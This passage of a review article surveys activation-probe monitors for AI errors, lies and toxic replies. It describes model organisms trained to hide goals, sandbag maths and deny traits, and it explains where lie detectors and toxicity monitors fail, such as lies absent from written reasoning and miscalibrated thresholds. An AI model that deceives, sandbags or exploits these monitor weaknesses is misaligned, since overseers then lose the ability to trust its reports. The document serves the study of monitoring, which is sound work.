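It failed on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, where its performance stayed near chance no matter how many trivia questions the team used for training. In such problems, the model may make its mistake only while working through the steps. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested whether errors could be predicted during the reasoning, using models that run text through the same layers repeatedly. A probe read the activations from the first 48 tokens of reasoning on logic questions, in cases where the model had not yet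 stated an answer. It predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.709 for a baseline that included the activation at the end of the prompt. The test included only 45 wrong answers, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

A score taken at the end of the question doesn't depend on the answer the model then writes. It can identify questions the model is likely to answer incorrectly, and the system could run a search before answering those. But it can't distinguish a correct answer from an incorrect one to the same question.

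### Rewording the statements

The monitors so far read fluent text. For *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, researchers at Meta and the University of Zurich tested whether activations still separate true from false when the text looks unusual. They used Azaria and Mitchell's statements and three sets of exam-style questions, each question joined to a right or wrong answer. They then altered the text in several ways:

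- adding one to five typing errors
- inserting stray punctuation, at intervals from every 25 characters down to every 5
- changing the word order to resemble the speech of Yoda, a *Star Wars* character ("Much to learn, you still have")
- translating the text into French or Spanish
- negating the statement and reversing its label

The team trained new probes on each altered version of the text and tested them on text altered in the same way, so a low score couldn't result from a mismatch between training and test wording.

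On Azaria and Mitchell's original statements, both linear and curved probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of at least 0.96. AUROC fell as typing errors and changes to punctuation and word order raised the text's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable it is to the model. For the curved probe, the slope of AUROC against perplexity was −0.43 on these statements, −0.46 on TruthfulQA, −0.77 on OpenBookQA and −1.76 on MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. Llama 3.1 70B had the steepest slopes, while those of the Gemma 3 models were close to zero.

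These slopes don't give the loss in AUROC points. The paper calls them standardised, but several have an absolute value above 1, which is impossible when both variables are fully standardised. If the slope is per unit of perplexity, a model that assigns low perplexities overall will get a steeper slope for the same loss of AUROC, so the ranking of models may be misleading. For Gemma 3 4B, the linear probe's slope was 0.00 with an error of 0.00 on all four datasets. This may be because the probe never learned to separate the statements, not because Gemma is robust.

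The team infers that truth representations depend on resemblance to familiar text. Perplexity is a reasonable measure of familiarity, since for OLMo, a model with public training data, altered versions with higher perplexity contained phrases that were rarer in that data (correlation −0.69). Probe performance also declined at a similar rate on the MMLU questions that Llama answered correctly, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the decline.

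But familiarity doesn't fully explain the results. Translation made the probes perform worse without making the text less predictable, and the probes were not most robust on the subjects with the most predictable text. Inserting punctuation every five characters may also stop the model from recognising the words, which is a different problem from storing facts shallowly. The team chose each layer using the original statements, so another layer might have worked better on the altered ones.

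The kind of text a monitor reads matters as much as the cause. A model assigns fairly high probabilities to its own responses as it writes them, so they should rarely be as unusual as these alterations. The results are more worrying for a monitor that checks text from users or other models, or text in other languages.

### Training on more varied text

Part of the problem is narrow training data, which probe builders can fix. Earlier researchers found that probes trained without negated statements failed on them, but in the brittleness study, negation caused no measurable loss for probes trained on such statements. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reports a severe failure of this kind. In models trained to give wrong answers, a direction learned from the original TruthfulQA questions had a near-perfect AUROC on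 questions in that form, but only 0.52–0.59 on reworded questions.

Obeso and colleagues provide the most relevant evidence for chatbot responses. On long answers, linear probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower in AUROC than probes trained on long answers, and adding more trivia didn't close the gap. On short answers, probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on short ones. If a builder can collect only one kind of labelled data, long answers are the better choice. Varied training data also helped with detecting lies. The most robust probe in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) came from adding another type of question to the training data.

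Training the probe on more varied examples can't fully solve the problem found in the brittleness study, because that study's probes had already trained on the altered text and their performance still declined. A full solution would require changing the model. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) reports that training Qwen3 8B on varied rewordings of questions made its answers more accurate under rewording, including on a second question set. This is encouraging, but the paper measured the model's answers, not a probe's ability to detect errors.

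Errors driven by a familiar name look harder to fix. The researchers who separated them from other errors also trained models to refuse questions they had answered wrongly, while still answering the ones they got right. The trained models refused 82% of the questions where the error had not depended on the name, but only 33% of those where it had. Catching the remaining errors probably requires checking claims against an outside source.

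## Flagging statements the model does not believe

An outside source can show that a claim is false, but not that it is a lie, because lying depends on what the model internally represents as true. For example, a model that wrongly represents Sydney as the capital of Australia lies if it answers "Canberra" in order to mislead, even though the answer is correct. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "knowing falsehood" for any statement that the model believes is false, even if it is objectively true.

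The label on a training or test example must depend on the model as well as the text, because the same denial can be a lie from one model and honest from another.

According to *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (2026), language models can deceive without lying, especially after seeing two examples of how to do it. A monitor for lies isn't designed to catch a misleading selection of true statements.

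### Establishing what a model believes

The usual test is to ask the model twice. Scale Labs' *MASK*, a benchmark built with the Center for AI Safety, first records a model's answer about, for example, the US poverty rate in 2020, then puts the model in a situation that gives it a reason to answer differently. A second answer that contradicts the first counts as a lie. Anthropic's alignment blog describes a similar check in which GPT-5 reviews the candidate lies.

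Asking a model the same question both neutrally and under pressure works for facts it states freely, but the pressure may change what the model represents as true as well as what it says. The method also fails for secrets such as a hidden goal, because the model will deny having the goal even when asked neutrally.

To study how models keep secrets, researchers train models to have a hidden trait and deny it. These are called model organisms, after the laboratory animals. But a model trained to say something false isn't necessarily lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model trained to claim that the sky is green. The model may come to represent the sky as green, or it may learn the sentence as a reflex.

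A survey of seven families of openly available model organisms found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. For three of the families, the original researchers had checked only the models' behaviour. One of these teams had trained its models to underperform on tests, and wrote that they "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". A lie detector that doesn't flag such a model's answers may be correct, because the model may not believe the answers are false.

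Testing a lie detector is also circular in a way that better experiments can't fully remove. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. A test set of verified lies can therefore contain only lies that some method has already exposed, and the lies that matter most may be harder to detect.

### Detecting the instruction to lie

Most lies in these experiments come from models told to lie, so a probe may detect the instruction rather than the lie. The best-known lie probe, often called the Apollo probe, comes from *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). In AISI's version, the training data pairs an instruction to be honest or deceptive with a factual statement cut off five words before its end. The probe learns from the last five remaining tokens, which usually come before the words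 that would make the statement true or false, so it mainly learns the effect of the instruction.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe responded far less to ordinary answers unrelated to deception, which suggested that it was partly detecting whether the text was about deception. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs*, found that probes of this type pick up spurious correlations and flag responses that aren't deceptive. They got better results when the instructions for the training data targeted specific kinds of deception.

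One probe may not suit every type of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, a single universal probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type improved it by 0.108. The second figure is an upper limit because the researchers picked those probes after seeing the results.

### Prompted lies in 31 models

Cooney and colleagues tried to cover many reasons for lying at once. They took trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked them again under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that induced lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stick to its story if challenged. The resulting test, Varied Deception, has about 5,000 examples. The researchers ran it on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and compared four detectors:

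- The Apollo probe scores every token of the answer and averages the scores.
- The Did-You-Lie probe adds the question "did you lie in the last message?" and reads the activation at the model's yes or no.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the answer. It uses the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and doesn't read activations.
- The chain-of-thought judge is GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the conversation and the model's written reasoning, but not the instruction to lie. It rates its confidence in a lie from 0 to 10, and a rating of 8 or more counts as a flag.

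The training data for the Did-You-Lie probe uses three instructions instead of the usual two. The model answered questions about which country a city is in after being told to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then double down. It was then asked whether it had lied. Both an honest model and one that doubled down would say "no", so the probe had to find some other difference between them. Asking whether the answer was honest or truthful, instead of whether it was a lie, worked slightly worse.

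All four detectors did better on more capable models. The rank correlation between a detector's performance and the model's score on a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. Earlier results on a stronger model had been poor, which might have meant that lies become harder to detect as models improve, so this result was encouraging. But the lies in this test were still ones the models had been asked to tell. Some of the role-play prompts may also have led models to adopt the false belief sincerely, in which case their answers were mislabelled as lies.

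### Models trained to lie

For a harder test, Cooney and colleagues trained seven kinds of their own model organisms from each of two related reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One kind believed the user was a man, another believed the user was a woman, and both denied knowing the user's gender. A third deliberately did badly on maths questions in English. The other four dodged requests that could increase animal suffering, flattered people who seemed to work at Anthropic, invented citations about AI safety, or promoted themselves over rival models. One combination of trait and model wouldn't lie consistently, which left 13 model organisms.

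The team first described the trait in a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation. They recorded the model's responses to about 2,000 questions written for that trait, mixed with ordinary trivia, and had GPT-5.5 make small corrections to them. They then removed the system prompt and trained the model on the corrected responses. After training, the model had the trait without any instruction.

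When one of these models translated a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasoned that the user was female and chose the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When the user asked directly about her gender, the model reasoned that it knew her gender but should deny knowing it, and then wrote that it had no information.

The researchers kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it believed otherwise. But they had trained the models on written reasoning, which could have made it just a learned habit, so they also checked whether the belief affected the models' behaviour on new tasks. The gender models behaved as intended in 60% of new cases on Qwen 3.5 and 78% on Qwen 3.6, and the maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. This is decent evidence of a belief, though the gender models' inconsistency leaves some doubt.

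The detectors then had to separate denials of the real trait from honest answers to similar questions, such as whether the model knew the user's age. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest answers that the detector leaves unflagged, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
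|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The chain-of-thought judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models. This overstates how well it detects lies, because the researchers had removed every lie whose reasoning didn't reveal what the model believed, and the judge read that same reasoning. A model that lied without writing down its intention would be much harder for the judge to catch.

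The probes fail partly because of their thresholds, which the team set so that each detector would flag 1% of responses to ordinary instructions. If a detector also flagged 1% of the honest answers in this test, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean a recall of about 5%, and 0.65 a recall of about 31%. The two probes have the same median AUROC, so the Did-You-Lie probe's advantage seems to come mainly from a threshold that transferred better to this test. Better thresholds would improve both probes' balanced accuracy but not their AUROC of 0.75, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

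The threshold had already been a problem in the original work on the Apollo probe, which reported a recall of at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent discrepancy in the released code, which calculated the threshold from individual tokens instead of whole responses. With the calculation corrected, recall fell to 73.2%.

To find out why performance dropped on the trained models, the team tested untrained models that were given the gender secret through the original system prompt. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier were again close to chance in balanced accuracy, so they seem unable to detect this kind of lie, whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.93, so the training probably caused its drop on the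 trained models.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that lie detectors may be useful as one auditing tool among several, but can't support a claim such as "there is less than a 5% chance that this model believes it has a dangerous goal". Their models probably don't represent the worst case, because they were built on two closely related base models, learned to lie from transcripts of prompted lying, and weren't trained to evade the detectors.

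### Training on many more falsehoods

A few months later, Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, reported much better results on AISI's models. They had collected 163,016 conversations from 28 kinds of source in a dataset called FIBS. Half of the conversations contained a knowing falsehood.

"Detecting Untruthful and Toxic Language Model Responses from Internal Concept Representations" uses falsehoods that contradict either something earlier in the same conversation or a very well-known fact, which avoids most of the difficulty of determining what the model believes. For example, if the conversation shows a failed test and the model then tells the user that all tests passed, nobody has to investigate its beliefs to label the statement as one it does not believe. The label also holds for any competent model that reads the conversation, so the same data can be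 used to train a probe for each model. A check with Claude Fable 5 put the share of wrong labels at 0.74%.

About three quarters of the examples add a follow-up question, such as "Did you answer accurately?", to an existing conversation. The first answer and the reply to the follow-up can each be honest or deceptive. A probe can't do well on these examples by detecting only whether the first answer was a lie, because the model may honestly admit the lie in its reply.

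The team uses the same trick when scoring a new response. They add "Did you respond truthfully?", write each possible reply in turn on the model's behalf, and subtract:

contrast = f("Yes") − f("No")

Here f is the probe's score for a falsehood. The contrast should be high if the response was a lie, because "Yes" is then a second lie and "No" is an honest confession, and low if the response was honest. Anything about the conversation that raises both scores equally, such as a suspicious topic, cancels out.

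The paper tests four probes, all of which read six layers spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth. The simplest probe averages linear probes from several layers. The most flexible, the axial probe, is a small transformer that combines information across both layers and tokens.

The team tested whether probes trained on visible contradictions could also detect lies that the conversation doesn't reveal. In one test, they selected exam questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then added a hint that led it to change its answer. On Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more, the axial probe separated the changed answers from honest ones almost perfectly. In another test, they asked models developed in China about 90 politically sensitive questions. All four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

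The political test was somewhat easier than it sounds, because the team used only answers that a Claude model labelled as clearly truthful or maximally deceptive. These labels show whether an answer is false, but the assumption that the model being probed knows better is based on its training. A probe might also be detecting the style of an official statement.

The closest comparison with AISI's study uses seven of its model organisms, all built on Qwen 3.6 27B, and an eighth that FAR.AI trained. For each, the axial probe had to distinguish the model's denials of its own hidden goal from its denials of goals it didn't have. AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on the maths model. The median was 0.908, compared with 0.75 for AISI's best probes on their larger set.

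A simpler method did just as well as the probe on hidden goals, so the larger dataset may not explain the probe's result. FAR.AI's baseline ignores activations and compares the probabilities the model assigns to the replies "No" and "Yes" after "Did you respond truthfully?". Its median AUROC was 0.913, with no training examples. Even a model that always answers "Yes" may assign that answer a lower probability after a lie. There is no sign that the probe adds anything to these probabilities on hidden goals, but it did better than the baseline on changed exam answers from some of the smaller models.

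The two studies also set their thresholds differently. AISI used unrelated text, as an auditor would have to. To measure recall on the hidden-goal test, FAR.AI used each model's honest answers in that test, which an auditor couldn't identify in advance. FAR.AI also kept only lies that a judge could recognise from the reasoning, although it didn't give the probes that reasoning. Neither study tested lies that the reasoning doesn't reveal.

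Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that their probe is right about the maths model and the label is wrong, because when asked in the abstract, the model doesn't necessarily believe that it underperforms. They cite tests with activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They also found that AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour. AISI's finding that the model reasons about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions doesn't contradict this, because a model might represent the habit only while doing maths. But accepting the argument as a rule is risky, because if every missed lie counts as proof that the model had no contrary belief, no result could show that a probe fails.

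FIBS has acknowledged limits: few of its examples include reasoning, most come from models other than the one under test, and many are simpler than real use. FAR.AI followed it in November with *SynthDeception* (2026), a fully synthetic dataset of more realistic scenarios in which agents work in several domains. The dataset is used to train new probes and to test the FIBS probes on unfamiliar material. Synthetic scenarios can add variety, but they don't establish what a model believes when the text doesn't indicate it.

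### Detecting the fine-tuning

A probe can also separate "honest" from "dishonest" models almost perfectly without detecting lies. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* compares two versions of each of five models, which range from 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. One version was fine-tuned on correct answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and the other on plausible wrong answers. A linear probe was then used to tell the two versions' activations apart.

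It did so with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 on all five models, compared with 0.73 to 0.84 for the best probes before the fine-tuning. In four of the models it reached 1.000 within the first three layers, which is suspiciously early for a concept as abstract as honesty.

The probe's scores may partly reflect traces of fine-tuning rather than honesty. A control experiment compared two more versions of each model, trained on random subsets of data with no difference in honesty between them. A probe could tell these apart with an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00, which shows that fine-tuning leaves a recognisable trace whatever its content. The direction of this trace was nearly perpendicular to the honesty direction, so the two are distinct, but it is hard to show how much the trace contributes to a probe's score when that score is already 1.000.

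In this study, AUROC dropped to 0.52–0.59 on reworded questions. The drop occurred in all five models and was about the same size whether the rewording used synonyms, a different sentence structure, or translation into another language and back. With 106 questions in each test, many of these scores are hard to distinguish from chance.

Oddly, the same probes transferred well to exam questions on other subjects, with an AUROC above 0.99 on four of the five models. Exam questions differ from the originals more than paraphrases do, so dependence on wording can't fully explain the weaker results on paraphrases. The trace of fine-tuning might explain the exam results, but it should have helped with the paraphrases too.

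The study isn't direct evidence about lies, because its author doesn't claim that the models still represented the right answers. But it does show a problem with testing a lie detector by comparing a dishonest model with an honest one. AISI mostly avoided this problem by comparing different answers from the same model. FAR.AI did compare two model organisms in one test, where both denied the same goal and only one had it, and the AUROC was 0.995. The trace is less of a worry there, because FAR.AI hadn't trained the probe to tell those two models apart and the contrast score cancels any constant difference between them.

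### Playing a role

FAR.AI's own model organism shows another way a model's belief can be hard to determine. When the system prompt said that the user was an enterprise customer, the model was trained to steer them towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so. It behaved normally for free-tier users. The probe caught 94% of the denials to enterprise customers at a false-positive rate of 2%, but flagged only 2% of the denials when free-tier users asked about the same goal.

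Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model plays a different character for free-tier users, and that this character doesn't "believe" it has the goal. If so, the probe is correct both times. But an auditor who tested only the free tier would still have missed the goal.

A reader commenting on Herrmann and Levinstein's 2023 post *Still no lie detector for LLMs* raised a similar worry, that a feature that seems to represent truth might do so only for a certain style of prompt in a model that has to play many characters. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* provides some evidence of this for other traits. The vectors extracted for traits such as assertiveness changed with the character the model was playing. A probe trained on the default assistant may therefore work less well when the model plays another character, which is often when a monitor is most needed.

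Two recent projects test this for truth. In *When Roleplaying, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) ask whether a model that plays Aristotle and says that the Sun orbits the Earth changes only its words or also what it represents as true. They compare false statements that people of the character's time believed with false statements on the same topics that those people did not believe. A probe that tracks present-day truth should score both kinds alike, since both are false today, while a probe that tracks what the character would say should score them differently.

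Ghosh (2026) reports a preliminary experiment in a forum post from November, *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*. He asked models from four families (Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo) to answer as a European scholar living in 1500. In that role, the models called 41% to 89% of the period's false beliefs true, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The truth probes' outputs also shifted towards "true". Ghosh is fairly confident of the effect but less certain of the mechanism, and he tested only linear probes.

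A monitor that compares the model's words with its truth score would have found little conflict to flag. That might be the right outcome if the model had temporarily adopted the scholar's beliefs. But when Ghosh removed the truth directions from the activations, the role's effect on the answers shrank by only 0% to 13%. A second probe, placed where the model writes its answer, correlated strongly with the answer (0.82 to 0.94) but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the effect. Most of the role's effect seems to have come from activity in the model that neither probe captured.

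That route matters less for monitoring than the fact that the truth score changed with the role. Before relying on a probe, a builder can at least measure this effect by having the model play several characters and comparing the probe's scores on the same true and false statements.

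## Flagging toxic responses

Recognising a toxic reply rarely requires knowing what the model represents as true. A person or a judge model can usually spot an insult from the text alone. A toxicity probe therefore has to offer some other advantage, such as lower cost, earlier warnings or better use of context.

A strong argument for probes is that they need little computation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to detect conversations that might lead to significant harm. The probes did about as well as medium-sized language models acting as judges, using about a millionth of the computation.

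Most chatbots display a reply while the model is still writing it, so if a judge waits for the complete reply, the user may already have read the abuse. A probe can score each token as it appears. Its input also reflects the whole conversation so far, which helps it judge a reply like "Sure, here are the steps", whose meaning depends on the request.

Probes may also make different mistakes from judges. The 2024 workshop paper *Activation Monitoring* found that simple probes were competitive with strong text classifiers at detecting harmful content and harder for attackers to fool, and that the two kinds of monitor made uncorrelated errors. If each missed 20% of harmful replies independently, a system that acted on a flag from either would miss 4%. But false alarms would also add up, so two monitors that each flagged 1% of acceptable replies would together flag nearly 2%.

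### Representing abuse and writing it

A model has to represent abuse to refuse it, so a probe can detect abuse in the activations of a model that is behaving well. Early work on toxicity probes used text that the model read rather than generated. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, gave GPT2-medium, a small older model, 561,808 online comments labelled toxic or non-toxic. A linear probe on the last layer's activations, averaged over all tokens, was 94% accurate on held-out comments. That figure is hard to judge without knowing what share of the comments were toxic.

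Lee and colleagues then trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred texts more likely and rejected ones less likely. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the average toxicity of the model's text, scored automatically from 0 to 1, fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the weights that promote toxic words had barely changed. The training had shifted the model's activations so that they no longer triggered those weights. When the researchers made just seven of the vectors that control this triggering ten times larger, toxicity rose again, to 0.458.

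*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej et al., 2024) found this explanation incomplete. In four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, the most toxic neurons accounted for only 2.5% to 24% of the reduction in toxicity, and the rest came from small shifts across the other neurons. But DPO again left the weights almost unchanged. Both studies suggest that training a model to avoid abuse doesn't remove its ability to represent it, though neither measured how a probe scores a polite refusal.

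### Four combinations of request and reply

Suppose one user asks for an insult about a colleague's accent, and the model either writes it or declines. Another user asks how to thank a colleague, and the model either suggests a friendly note or answers with an insult. A response monitor should flag the two insults and pass the other two replies.

Suppose the activation at the end of each reply has only two numbers. The first is 2 if the request is abusive, the second is 2 if the reply is abusive, and each is 0 otherwise. The table shows the scores from three difference-in-means probes. The first two are trained on all four cases, one with labels for requests and the other with labels for replies. The third is trained only on the two cases where the request and reply have the same label.

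| Request | Reply | Should flag? | Request labels (threshold 2) | Reply labels (threshold 2) | Matching cases only (threshold 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | Abusive | Yes | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Abusive | Polite refusal | No | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Harmless | Abusive | Yes | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Harmless | Friendly | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The request-trained probe wrongly flags the polite refusal and misses the unprovoked insult. Training on ToxicChat's labels would produce this kind of probe, because those labels describe requests. The third probe scores both mismatched cases exactly at its threshold, because its training data doesn't show whether the request or the reply matters.

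The cost of these errors depends on how often each case occurs. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, gave about 6,000 requests to seven open models and had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite label the 41,944 usable replies. The labels for requests and replies agreed only 50.46% of the time. The published totals imply roughly these counts:

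| | Harmful reply | Safe reply |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious request | 1,490 | 20,730 |
| Benign request | 50 | 19,680 |

A perfect detector of malicious requests would therefore catch about 97% of the harmful replies, but it would also flag about 51% of the safe ones, and only about 7% of the replies it flagged would be harmful. Whether a reply is harmful also depends on the model. At least one model gave a harmful reply to 509 of the requests, but all seven did so for only 18 of them.

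This corpus represents toxicity imperfectly. About 84% of its malicious requests come from collections of prompt injections, which try to override a model's instructions and need not ask for anything abusive. The reply label also depends on whether the model complied with a malicious intent, which almost rules out a harmful reply to a benign request. A chatbot's insult to a polite user might not be labeled harmful, so the 97% probably overstates how well a request detector would catch toxic replies.

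The third probe's problem also occurs in practice. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report from the company Astroware AI, describes a judge, a small language model that reads a conversation and scores each token of the reply. Of 144,721 unsafe replies in its training data, 97.8% were harmful from the first token, so the judge could do well by looking only at the request. A probe on the monitored model could do the same if it were trained on this data.

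To test for this, the team wrote a safe and an unsafe reply to each request. The judge got only 13.9% of these pairs right. If a pair counts as correct only when both verdicts are right, guessing at random on each reply would get 25%.

The team then trained the judge on 106,043 additional replies, about half of them safe. About half of the new unsafe replies began harmlessly and turned harmful later. The team labeled the tokens before that point "safe" and those after it "unsafe". Averaging the weights of the old and new versions of the judge raised the mean F1 on six response benchmarks from 72.8% to 83.6% and cut false positives by 38%. A probe builder can use the same two remedies, matched replies and "unsafe" labels that start where the harm starts.

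### Scores for requests and scores for replies

Many monitors that use little compute process only the request. Anthropic says it does this in its own work because a request classifier processes the same text as the main model and can share that model's computation, and because requests contain most of the tokens that a system has to process.

Reported scores for these monitors are often high. *Efficient Detection of Toxic Prompts in Large Language Models* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares the activation at the end of a request with the activations for descriptions of toxic requests at every layer, then passes the closest match from each layer to a small neural network. On RealToxicityPrompts, a public dataset, the method classified requests, rather than replies, with 96.39% accuracy and a false-positive rate of 2.00%.

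Scores for replies are lower. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses the activations just after the model writes its first token to predict whether the complete reply will be harmful. At each layer, a linear probe with a penalty on the number of weights it uses selects the most informative positions in the activation. The method groups positions whose values rise and fall together, averages each group, and passes the averages from all layers to a small neural network.

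Three language models labeled each full reply, and the team kept only the replies on which all three agreed, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. The table shows F1 as a percentage for a monitor trained on one dataset and tested either on that dataset or on the other four.

| Training dataset | Llama 3.1 8B, same dataset | Llama 3.1 8B, other four | Qwen3 8B, same dataset | Qwen3 8B, other four |
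|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmEval | 78.5 | 59.3 | 83.1 | 61.7 |
| S-Eval | 73.7 | 58.6 | 72.0 | 72.2 |
| CatQA | 63.7 | 49.4 | 74.5 | 58.7 |
| ToxicChat | 79.3 | 52.7 | 81.5 | 64.5 |
| WildJailbreak | 70.5 | 41.9 | 72.5 | 59.6 |

These scores look better than they are. The reported accuracies and F1 scores are consistent with each other only if F1 here is the average of one score for harmful replies and another for harmless ones. On that measure, a monitor that never flags anything scores between 33% and 50% when harmful replies are the minority, so the Llama monitors' average of about 52% on unfamiliar datasets is poor. On ToxicChat, the figures imply that F1 for harmful replies alone is about 66% for Llama and 70% for Qwen.

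The highest score in the table, 83.1% for Qwen on HarmEval, seems to depend on a single harmful reply among 94 test examples. The monitor caught that reply and raised one false alarm. Qwen refused so often that the test can hardly measure recall.

Wang and colleagues' detector beat the other activation-based detectors they tried in nine of ten comparisons, and it beat the polynomial probe in all ten. This suggests that the first token's activations help predict whether a reply will be toxic, at least for familiar kinds of request. But a reply that starts politely and turns abusive later may look harmless at the first token.

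It isn't clear how much more useful a warning at the first token is than one slightly later. Mishra, Aggarwal and their team found that text classifiers trained on complete replies reached about 85–95% of their full performance after reading 30% of the reply. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) trained a separate monitor on 29,000 examples with token-level labels. After reading the first 18% of tokens on average, it performed about as well as classifiers that read complete replies. Activations may be more useful when the wording shows few signs of harm. *AERIC* (2026) uses them during generation to anticipate implicitly harmful dialogue.

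### False alarms from vocabulary

Lee and colleagues found that the words most similar to their toxicity probe's direction inside the model were obscenities. Yang's team found much the same in its four models. A probe that relies on such words may flag a reply that quotes a slur to explain why it is offensive. Lenin and colleagues describe similar mistakes by their judge, which reacted to "coke" the drink and to "kill the lights".

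The most detailed study of this error, *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026), concerns hazardous science, where a harmless discussion between experts uses the same terms as a request for a weapon. It examines probes that score a conversation token by token. Earlier training methods let a few high scores dominate, so a single technical term could trigger a flag. Adding harmless scientific conversations to the training data had not eliminated the problem.

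Their remedy makes the probe gather evidence from more of the text. If zₜ is the probe's score at token t, the first step averages the latest 16 scores:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

An earlier method used these windows but gave most of the weight to the highest-scoring ones. He and colleagues instead average the eight highest-scoring windows with equal weight during training. For harmless conversations, they also penalise the probe when its scores vary widely among the suspicious windows. They exempt harmful conversations because the evidence in them may lie in separate places.

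A reply about the history of a slur might contain the slur as one token with a score of 8, while every other token scores −1. With a threshold of 0, a monitor that uses the highest token score flags the reply. A monitor that uses the eight highest-scoring windows does not flag it, because even a 16-token window containing the slur averages only (8 − 15)/16, or about −0.44. This second monitor would flag a reply with 23 consecutive abusive tokens that each score 1, because they fill eight overlapping windows.

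The remedy can still produce both misses and false alarms. If a three-token insult scores 3 per token, the highest window average is (9 − 13)/16 = −0.25, so the monitor misses it. If the quoted slur scores 20 instead of 8, every window that contains it averages 0.31. Sixteen overlapping windows contain the slur, so it alone can account for all eight of the highest windows.

In the hazardous science tests, the new method raised recall at a 1% false-positive rate by 35.55%, apparently relative to the earlier method's recall. The earlier method's AUROC was already 97.40%, and the new method closed 31.2% of the gap to 100%, which implies an AUROC of about 98.2%.

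The team also measured each change separately on chemistry conversations, using a version of AUROC that gives more weight to low false-positive rates. On Llama 3.1 8B, the earlier method scored 78.93%, the eight-window average 80.96%, and the average with the penalty 81.68%. The last two figures each have a standard deviation above 2.5 points, so the gain on Llama is uncertain. Together, the two changes added 2.8 points on Qwen3 8B and 1.7 points on Gemma 2 9B, with standard deviations below 1 point.

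Most of this gain may not carry over to toxicity, because ordinary chatbot abuse probably resembles the six more general test sets more than the scientific data. On those general sets, the method beat the earlier one by only 0.3 to 1.1 points. Their conversations averaged about 300 tokens, compared with about 3,000 in the scientific data, and their definitions of harm were looser. He et al. also report that performance still drops in long harmless conversations full of technical terms, so it might also drop in a long discussion of slurs among content moderators.

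A toxicity monitor also has to catch very short insults, so Lenin and colleagues required their rule to be able to stop a harmful reply of one to three tokens. It flags a reply if one token has a probability of at least 0.975 of being unsafe, or if two consecutive tokens both reach 0.70. This catches short abuse, but a single token wrongly scored at 0.975 or higher is enough to flag a harmless reply. Test data for either approach should include quoted slurs and one-line insults, and the builder should report the errors on each separately.

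### Predicting the reply before it is written

A monitor that warned before the first toxic word could prevent anyone from seeing the abuse. It would have to detect what the model is about to do, but a probe can appear to do this by recognising situations in which models often misbehave. *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* (Fomin, David and LeVi, ICML 2026) reports three negative results.

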